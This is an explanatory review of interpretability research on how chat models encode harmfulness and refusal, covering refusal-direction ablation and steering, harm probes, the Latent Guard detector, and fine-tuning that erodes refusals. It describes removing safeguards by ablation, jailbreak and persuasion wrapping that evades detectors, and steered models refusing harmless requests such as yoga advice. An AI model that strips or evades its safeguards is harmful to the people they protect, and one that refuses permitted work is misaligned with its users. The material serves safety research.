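# Internal representations of danger in language models and whether they control refusal and caution

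## What it means for a model to represent danger and act on it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through further training, part of which aims to make it refuse to help with a poisoning, for example, or warn someone who is about to mix bleach with another cleaner. Both behaviours depend on numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the reply. Some of these numbers form patterns that differ systematically between dangerous and harmless inputs. Any such pattern is a danger representation, whatever the kind of danger. Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure, strengthen or delete the pattern while the model runs.

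Researchers examine a model's internals because a transcript alone can't show why the model answered a harmful request. The model may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The first problem requires better detection, while the second requires a better link from detection to behaviour. The second problem is called the recognition-action gap, a difference between what a model's internals or stated judgments show about a danger and what the model does about it.

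### Harm, hazard and threat

People use the word "danger" for at least three things, and studies often run them together.

A request is harmful if a full answer would help to injure somebody. A polite request for a forged prescription is harmful because of what it asks for, even though its wording isn't alarming. The standard safe response to a harmful request is to refuse. Models can also make the mistake of refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a stuck process.

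A situation can be hazardous even if nobody intends harm, as with a cracked column in a photograph or two medicines that a patient should not take together. Refusing is often the wrong response to a hazard. The patient needs a warning, and a software agent that is about to delete the wrong files should stop and ask, so caution includes more than refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sort replies into six kinds, including clarifying questions and limited safe help, and criticize standard evaluations for often counting a clarifying question as a refusal.

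A text or picture, such as a ghost story, can also be about threat or fear without endangering anyone. A model needs some internal pattern for fear to write a ghost story, but that pattern may have no connection with refusing or warning. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested for such a connection by extracting a fear signal from emotional photographs and injecting it while a model judged earthquake-damaged buildings.

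### From prompt to reply

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. The usual way of picturing what happens there comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

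new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) works on each token's vector separately. Layers only add to these vectors, so what one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

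A conversation is also one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a template wraps each message in control tokens. A typical prompt consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn and, in many models, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The markers vary between models, even between two built from the same base model.

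The template tokens after the instruction are a good place to read activations because, within one model, they are the same for every prompt. If their activations differ between a harmful and a harmless request, the difference must have come from the instruction through attention. They are also the last tokens the model processes before the first word of its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues read activations at the last token of the instruction, where the request is complete, and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the reply is about to begin.

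### Directions, probes and features

The simplest way to find a danger representation is to subtract two averages. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, fixes a layer and a token position, and computes

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This difference in means is a direction in activation space along which harmfulness seems to vary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a difference in means to find the refusal direction described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

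Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts average (4, 5, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now take a single activation, x = (3, 1, 2). Its projection onto the direction, the amount of r̂ it contains, is

r̂ · x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6

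Steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs. Adding the full difference gives (6, 5, 2), and the projection rises from 2.6 to 7.6. Ablation removes the direction instead:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ = (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2)

The projection of x′ onto the direction is zero, and the third number stays at 2 because the direction has no component there. In a real model, Arditi and colleagues steer at one layer but ablate at every layer and every token, which stops later layers from adding the direction back.

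All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others. They add that a direction that can steer refusal may not be the only structure in the model that affects refusal.

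A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes a score, w · x + b, from an activation x and classifies the input as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights w also form a direction. Training picks the direction that best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which can differ from the direction between the two groups' averages.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector with a perfect AUROC still misses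 every harmful prompt if its operator sets the alarm threshold too high. It also depends on the data used to measure it. When the prompts in use differ from those in training (distribution shift), the earlier AUROC guarantees very little.

Probes and averages both require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

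x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with almost every weight f equal to zero

The SAE's training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of the dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, which researchers label after training by checking which texts activate it. Many features match a concept that people can name. To ablate feature i, researchers subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activation. The sum never reconstructs the activation exactly, and the remainder may contain something the model needs.

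### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

Evidence that a model "represents danger" can vary widely in strength. Zhou distinguishes three standards, and most disputes in this area become clearer once one asks which of them a result meets. The signal is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, sufficient if adding it changes the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail.

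Decodability is the easiest to show and to overinterpret. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed a model uses whatever a probe finds. The toy example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the third number in the vector exceeds 1.5. A probe along (0.6, 0.8, 0) might separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. But ablating that direction from x leaves the third number at 2, so the model still refuses. Steering along it doesn't affect refusal either, because no later layer uses the information the probe found.

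A real residual stream can easily carry information that the model doesn't use, because it has thousands of dimensions and old information stays in it by default. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies harm in the training set, such as violent vocabulary. Barez and colleagues describe a partial check, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe scores nearly as well as the first, the first score is weak evidence about what the model encodes. Even a good result on this check doesn't show whether the model uses the signal.

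*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect a model's answers, using a probe for truth rather than danger. The researchers ranked the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sharply the model's True or False answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random sets. On statements held back from the ranking, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the results is more certain than the size of the difference. These results are a reason for caution about harm probes, but they don't establish how any particular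 harm probe would fare in a similar test.

Steering tests whether a representation is sufficient to cause refusal. If adding the harmful-minus-harmless vector makes a model refuse a request for a soup recipe, the later layers evidently respond to that vector. But they may be responding to a value that no natural prompt would produce, so a successful result leaves some doubt about what the model relies on in ordinary use. A good experiment also tests a random vector of the same length, to check that not just any large change to the activations causes refusal.

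Ablation removes a representation to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have used the information even if its behaviour does not change, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. A change in behaviour is also hard to interpret, because removing a direction can damage the model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also checked that the model still gave a valid answer after each ablation.

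Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated for decades what counts as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a form the rest of the system could use, and states that the system actually uses. Researchers in different fields call any of the three a "representation". The broad definition of a danger representation requires only that a state carry information about danger, whereas gating requires that the model use it. A danger representation gates behaviour if changing it, with the input held fixed, changes whether the model refuses or acts cautiously. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

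Whether a model uses a representation may also depend on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, which ties representation to the information a system uses for one particular task, and raises the objection that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. This matters in practice for danger, because a signal that gates refusals in chat might do nothing when the same model operates a computer. Evidence for gating covers only the behaviour and setting tested, and showing that it holds elsewhere requires another experiment.

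### Discrimination and criterion

Behaviour needs a careful measure as well. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests sounds safer than one that refuses 80%, but the comparison means little until one knows how many harmless requests each of them refuses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human observers, handles both figures together. Let the hit rate H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Let z be the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

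d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In this theory, every input produces some amount of evidence for danger. The amounts for harmful and harmless inputs form two overlapping bell curves, and the model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The model needs a lot of evidence to refuse when c is high and refuses readily when c is negative.

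Suppose one model has H = 0.9 and F = 0.2, and another has H = 0.8 and F = 0.1. Both have a d′ of 2.12, so they separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. Their criteria are −0.22 and +0.22, and the first model refuses more harmful requests only because its lower criterion makes it refuse more requests of both kinds.

Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not, their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Judged by accuracy alone, the models would look equally good, even though they need opposite corrections.

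The right value of the criterion c for a model depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a needless refusal does. Baker and colleagues mention a similar case, an animal that treats too many rustles as predators, which is sensible if fleeing harms it much less than being eaten.

The criterion is also fairly easy to shift. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the values for those models are rough.

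The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and they fail when a model refuses everything or nothing in a category, because z is then infinite. Researchers avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the total number of cases, which can change the results considerably when the test is small.

Under the same assumptions, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, so a probe and a model's refusals can be compared on the same scale. If a probe reaches 0.99 on requests that the model's refusals separate at only 0.76, the model may have a recognition-action gap. The difference doesn't prove it, because the probe may be reading a signal that the later layers never use.

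### The questions at issue

The first group of questions concerns mechanism. Do models encode the harm in a request separately from the decision to refuse it? How much does refusal depend on a single direction, and which components connect the detection of harm to refusal? Why do models sometimes comply with requests that their activations represent as harmful, and does this also happen with hazards in medicine, retrieved documents and computer tasks? If strengthening a fear representation makes a model more cautious, does its sensitivity (d′) improve, or does only its criterion (c) shift?

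A developer who wants to rely on a probe also needs to know whether it detects harm or the wording that harmful prompts tend to share, and whether it still works on the traffic of a deployed system. Before using steering, the developer needs to know whether it can make a model safer without making it refuse harmless requests or damaging its other abilities.

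## How models encode that a request is harmful

A well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Any direction in its activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones will therefore also roughly separate the prompts it is about to refuse from those it is about to answer, which makes it hard to tell which distinction the direction represents. Researchers used to read activations mainly at the last token of the whole prompt, and they often treated the refusal direction there as a measure of harm. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested whether chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families encode harm and refusal as a single signal.

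### Sorting prompts by harm and by refusal

Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded instructions into four groups, according to whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones served as reference points because their activations form two clusters at each layer. The researchers then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. An accepted harmful instruction should lie near the refused harmful ones if the activations track harm, and near the accepted harmless ones if they track whether the model will refuse.

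The result depended on the token:

| Instruction | What the model did | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by harm. Just before the reply, they cluster by what the model is about to do.

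Zhao and colleagues compared these two positions because deleting the template tokens after the instruction had made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. They also looked at neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

The same clusters would appear if the template token also tracked harm and the model accepted some harmful instructions because it had misjudged them as harmless by that point. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

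Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the difference between the two positions on 15 chat models. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the AUROC with which A's harm score picks out A's own refusals among these prompts, and π_B the same for B. Their statistic is

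Π = π_A + π_B − 1

B answered every prompt that A refused. If both scores depended only on the request and ranked the prompts identically, then π_B would equal 1 − π_A and Π would be zero. A positive Π means each model's score follows its own decisions. The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, using the model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal word as the score gave 0.45.

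The split also depends on the layer. In the early layers, the template token was as independent of the model's decision as the instruction token was, and its link to refusal appeared only about 40 to 50% of the way through the network. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the test would miss a tendency to refuse that all the models share, because it would not raise Π.

### The harmfulness direction and the reply inversion test

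To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the template tokens instead. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

But two directions can differ in angle and still have the same function. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so we can't distinguish them by counting refusals. That requires a test in which recognising harm and refusing produce different words, such as the reply inversion test.

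The researchers rewrite an instruction, such as one to make a cake, as a statement that the user wants to make a cake. They then ask the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb. The model therefore has to answer affirmatively when it recognises harm, whereas in ordinary chat it would refuse.

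Steering the cake prompt along the harmfulness direction changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No". Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on harmful prompts. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from the bomb prompt changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and adding the refusal direction also pushes it to "No".

The bomb prompt is the stronger evidence of the two. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that the prompt is harmless. If the direction represented a judgment of harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The harmfulness direction doesn't simply favour affirmative words either, since it makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

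A reader of the online write-up objected to the word "refusal" in this experiment, because a model that refuses declines to answer, whereas "No" is an answer. If steering along the refusal direction produces "No", it hasn't produced a refusal, which seems to undermine the claim that this direction controls refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name refers to the direction's function, which is to make the model output words that express refusal in the given context, whether an apology or a "No". They accepted that this may be shallower than a real decision to decline. They said that without the two prescribed answers, a steered model might ignore the question and decline, or might still answer with something like "No".

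This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the cake result. If the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely, the answer would stay "No" even if the direction also raised the model's estimate of harm somewhat. The experiment therefore shows that the refusal direction works mainly through something other than the harm judgment, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on that judgment. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger because that direction moves the answer both ways. Adding it to a harmless request is also enough to make the model refuse.

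### Different harms, different directions

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. They suggest this could help explain why fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to accept one kind of unsafe request also weakens its safety in other areas. The fine-tuning may mostly change a refusal signal that all the categories share. They leave testing this hypothesis to later work.

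Other work also finds structure specific to particular categories of harm. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes on the residual stream averaged 89% accuracy on test prompts but only 60% on prompts from other sources. Each probe learned from only ten harmful examples, so some of that drop may come from overfitting rather than real differences between harms.

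An exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace used far more data, with 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories, on the open model OLMo 3 7B. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs were fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations was much further away. None of the categories merged into a single general direction, even in the finished model.

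The "harmfulness direction" a researcher finds depends on how they read the activations as well as on the dataset. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two reading methods on four small chat models. One took the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other read only the last template token. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 when applied to the other method's activations. Removing the template-token direction hardly affected detection by the other method. The large angle is consistent with models representing harm and refusal separately, but Llorente-Saguer notes that the measurements can't show whether the methods find two features or two views of one.

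### What survives fine-tuning toward compliance

If harm and refusal are separate signals, training should be able to stop a model from refusing without removing its ability to detect harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm signal at the end of the instruction barely changed.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test with harmless training data, which can also weaken refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to answer a request about robbing a bank after a short period of training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions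 and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics word problems.

The harm probes were trained on the original models and then applied unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. This tests whether the original readout still works after fine-tuning, whereas retraining a probe on each new model would show only that the information was still there in some form.

At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests. Its AUROC never fell below 0.998, even in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 92% of harmful requests, and the separation between the two groups (measured as d′ on the probe's scores) stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size. At the last template token, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 in the other versions. The scores of harmful requests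 had moved toward those of harmless requests, which had stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the bank request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at this token after training on Alpaca, but was still at 1.01 after training on the mathematics problems.

Some of this change has nothing to do with harm. Fine-tuning trains the model on the first word of its answers, which it computes at the template token, so other information there should shift as well. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for the length of the request, which kept 0.58 of its separation in the versions with weakened refusal. The harm readout lost more, and its loss followed the loss of refusal much more closely. The more a version's compliance with harmful requests rose, the less harm separation remained at the template token (a rank correlation of −0.87). The study doesn't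 show that this change causes the compliance, because the researchers didn't steer or ablate anything.

Cao and colleagues also tested the probes in the original chat models on harmful requests from new sources and on harmless requests that sound harmful. The template-token probe flagged 97 to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 47 to 83% of the harmless ones. The probe at the last token of the request flagged 27 to 51% of the harmful requests and 1 to 6% of the harmless ones. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.7 for the template token and 1.5 for the request token, with criteria of about −1.2 and +1.0. By this rough calculation, the two probes separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag a request. This supports a weaker claim than the idea that one position encodes an accurate judgment of harm and the other only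 a tendency to refuse.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. Its purpose is to catch harmful requests that get past a model's refusals, and to spot harmless ones that the model refuses needlessly. For each model it uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, and it averages the activations of each group at the last instruction token. A new request gets the score

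score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

where h is the request's activation at a given layer, μ₊ is the harmful average and μ₋ the harmless one. If the cosine similarity at one layer is 0.82 with the harmful average and 0.74 with the harmless one, that layer contributes +0.08. Latent Guard flags the request if the overall score is zero or more.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Some test prompts had obtained answers to harmful requests by wrapping them in persuasive arguments. With Qwen2 as the host model, Latent Guard classified 75% of these persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the host model had wrongly refused. Across attack methods, Zhao and colleagues rated it as comparable to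 Llama Guard 3 or better.

Later comparisons have instead favored Llama Guard. Llorente-Saguer tested both detectors on undisguised requests, and Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.994 for Llama Guard 3. The gap was much wider when false alarms were held to 1%, with Latent Guard catching 57.6% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 catching 93.2%.

Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard exactly and tested it on reworded prompts, including harmful requests in slang or with persuasive framing and harmless requests with a few violent-sounding words. Latent Guard's median AUROC across 15 models was 0.62, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.75 for a simple classifier based on word counts. Both beat Latent Guard in every model, though the word-count classifier had more training examples. When they set Latent Guard's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the host model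 refused, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the host models refused 32%.

The detector did worst when the same jailbreak wrapping (text designed to get round a model's refusals) surrounded both harmful and harmless requests. Its two error rates, the share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged, added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model. Random guessing would give a total of 1.0, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

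Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC 0.12 higher than Latent Guard's even on persuasive framing, where Latent Guard had looked strongest. The two studies used different prompts and host models, but the difference in their measures could also explain much of the conflict. The persuasion prompts in the 2025 test were all harmful, so accuracy on them is only the share of harmful prompts flagged. Llama Guard 3 may have generally scored those prompts higher than harmless ones but still missed many because its threshold for flagging was too high.

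Latent Guard does poorly on the reworded prompts partly because its method is so simple. A linear probe at the same token, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, scored 0.81 on these prompts, while Latent Guard scored 0.65 with the same examples. But a classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text instead of the model's activations did about as well as the probe, so it is unclear how much such probes detect beyond wording.

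### Before safety training

A model learns to predict text in pretraining, before any training to refuse requests. That text includes plenty of crime and violence, so the model could learn from it to represent harm without learning to refuse.

Llorente-Saguer compared three versions of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families: the pretrained base model, the chat model, and a chat model whose refusal direction other developers had removed from the weights. Directions fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.982. Within a family, the three versions differed by at most 0.013, and removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Cao and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that also found harmfulness decodable in base models.

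A high AUROC in a base model is weak evidence by itself that the model represents harm. Maruyama and Pace tested 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Their harm directions scored about 0.9 or more from the start, when the weights were still close to random and the model could not have learned anything about harm. The directions were picking up words that harmful prompts tend to share. When Maruyama and Pace had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, and later checkpoints scored higher, though the rise was uneven. So a harm signal that goes beyond shared vocabulary seems to develop during pretraining, but later than the original test suggests.

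They also took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the finished chat model. The earliest directions either broke its output or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward raised refusals modestly, and those from after the later training stages raised them strongly, even when added in small amounts. This is evidence that pretraining produces a direction the finished model can use. It is weaker evidence about the earlier checkpoints, since a direction might have worked in the model it came from and lost its effect as the activation space changed.

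Training a base model into a chat assistant changes that space, more in some model families than in others. In three of the four families that Llorente-Saguer tested, the harm direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat versions, and the base model's direction still worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma-3, it rotated by 73 degrees. With false alarms held to 1%, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the Gemma-3 chat model. A newly fitted direction caught 75.1%, so the signal was still there.

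Safety training seems mainly to add a connection from the harm signal to the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that a base model tended to continue refusing when researchers began its reply with a few words of refusal, so it mainly lacked the tendency to start a refusal. This fits the fine-tuning results, where the readout changed just before the first word of the answer but stayed intact at the end of the request. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method meant to strengthen the connection directly by tying the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the reply.

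At least in OLMo, adding a harm direction affects refusal more than subtracting one. Maruyama and Pace could make the chat model refuse nearly every prompt by adding a harm direction, but subtracting one only modestly lowered its refusal rate from a baseline of about 32% on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. They infer that the harm signal is only one of the contributors to refusal.

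## How one internal direction controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, a year before Zhao and colleagues distinguished models' representations of harm from those of refusal. The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Most later work on refusal builds on this experiment, including work that revises its findings.

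### Choosing the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

To choose among them, the researchers needed a quick estimate of how likely a model is to refuse. Each model opens most of its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens as the first word of the reply, then

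refusal metric = ln(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 0.5 and about 2.2 when P is 0.9. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and picked the one whose ablation gave the lowest metric on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to push the average metric on harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output might prevent refusals just by blocking the word "I".

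In Llama-3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12 and the first template token after the instruction. Ablating it lowered the metric on harmful prompts to −9.7, equivalent to a P of about 0.006%, and adding it raised the metric on harmless prompts to 7.7. Llama-3 70B passed the second test only narrowly, with a score of 0.13. In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last template token.

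### Removing it and adding it

In the main tests, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions without intervention. Refusals fell sharply when Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction ablated explained that the Earth is round.

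Ablation probably doesn't stop refusals by making a model unable to produce the usual phrases, since the ablated Llama-3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence when told to repeat one. General damage to the model also seems an unlikely explanation. Across the 13 models, scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where every model did somewhat worse. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, so a model that refuses less might well answer them differently.

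In the opposite test, the researchers added the vector at its original layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked. With the vector added, it refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and might strain the body. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, which it described as illegal and unethical, and to write an essay on lowering the voting age, replying that voting should not be encouraged.

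Together, the two tests show that the direction gates refusal in these models.

### What the direction stands for

The invented dangers suggest that the added vector makes the model represent yoga as dangerous, but a vector that only makes the model begin a refusal could produce the same replies. After writing that it is unable to help, Gemma may invent a danger because the refusals it learned from presumably gave harm as the reason.

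The way Arditi and colleagues chose the vector doesn't settle whether it represents harm or refusal. They derived every candidate by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, which favours a harm signal, but then kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal. They say that "refusal direction" describes the vector's function, and that the vector could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test is evidence against the harm interpretation, because adding the refusal direction made a model deny that a bomb request was harmful.

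Base models provide some evidence that the direction initially represents something other than refusal, because it is active in them before they have learned to refuse. Arditi and colleagues measured how closely the activations of four base models aligned with the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models. The alignment was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists.

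*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model from the same contrast that gives the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Unrelated directions with comparable statistics rarely exceeded 0.07, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction. But the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, and Reblitz-Richardson infers that post-training builds most of the refusal direction from scratch.

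The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts in a base model lie 10 units apart on average. With a cosine of 0.155, they lie 1.55 units apart along the chat model's refusal direction. If individual prompts vary by only 0.5 units along that direction, the two groups separate clearly, even though most of the difference between them lies in other directions. Shared vocabulary might also explain part of the base-model result, as it did in Maruyama and Pace's near-random checkpoints.

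In OLMo-3, ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to 0 on Reblitz-Richardson's prompts but hardly changed the model's score on moral judgments (0.73 versus 0.75). To see what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of moral directions, whereas the effect on moral judgments grew with the size of the set. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than on everything the model encodes about right and wrong. However, about three-quarters of what drove refusal in the test lay outside the moral directions, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal appeared to draw on broader moral content.

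The refusal direction represents danger in a broad sense, since it tracks harm on ordinary prompts. But it could have the same effects on behaviour without meaning "this is dangerous", and there is stronger evidence that it mainly promotes refusal.

### Many directions with the same effect

A difference in means yields one vector for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other vectors would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They started with a random vector and adjusted it toward three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

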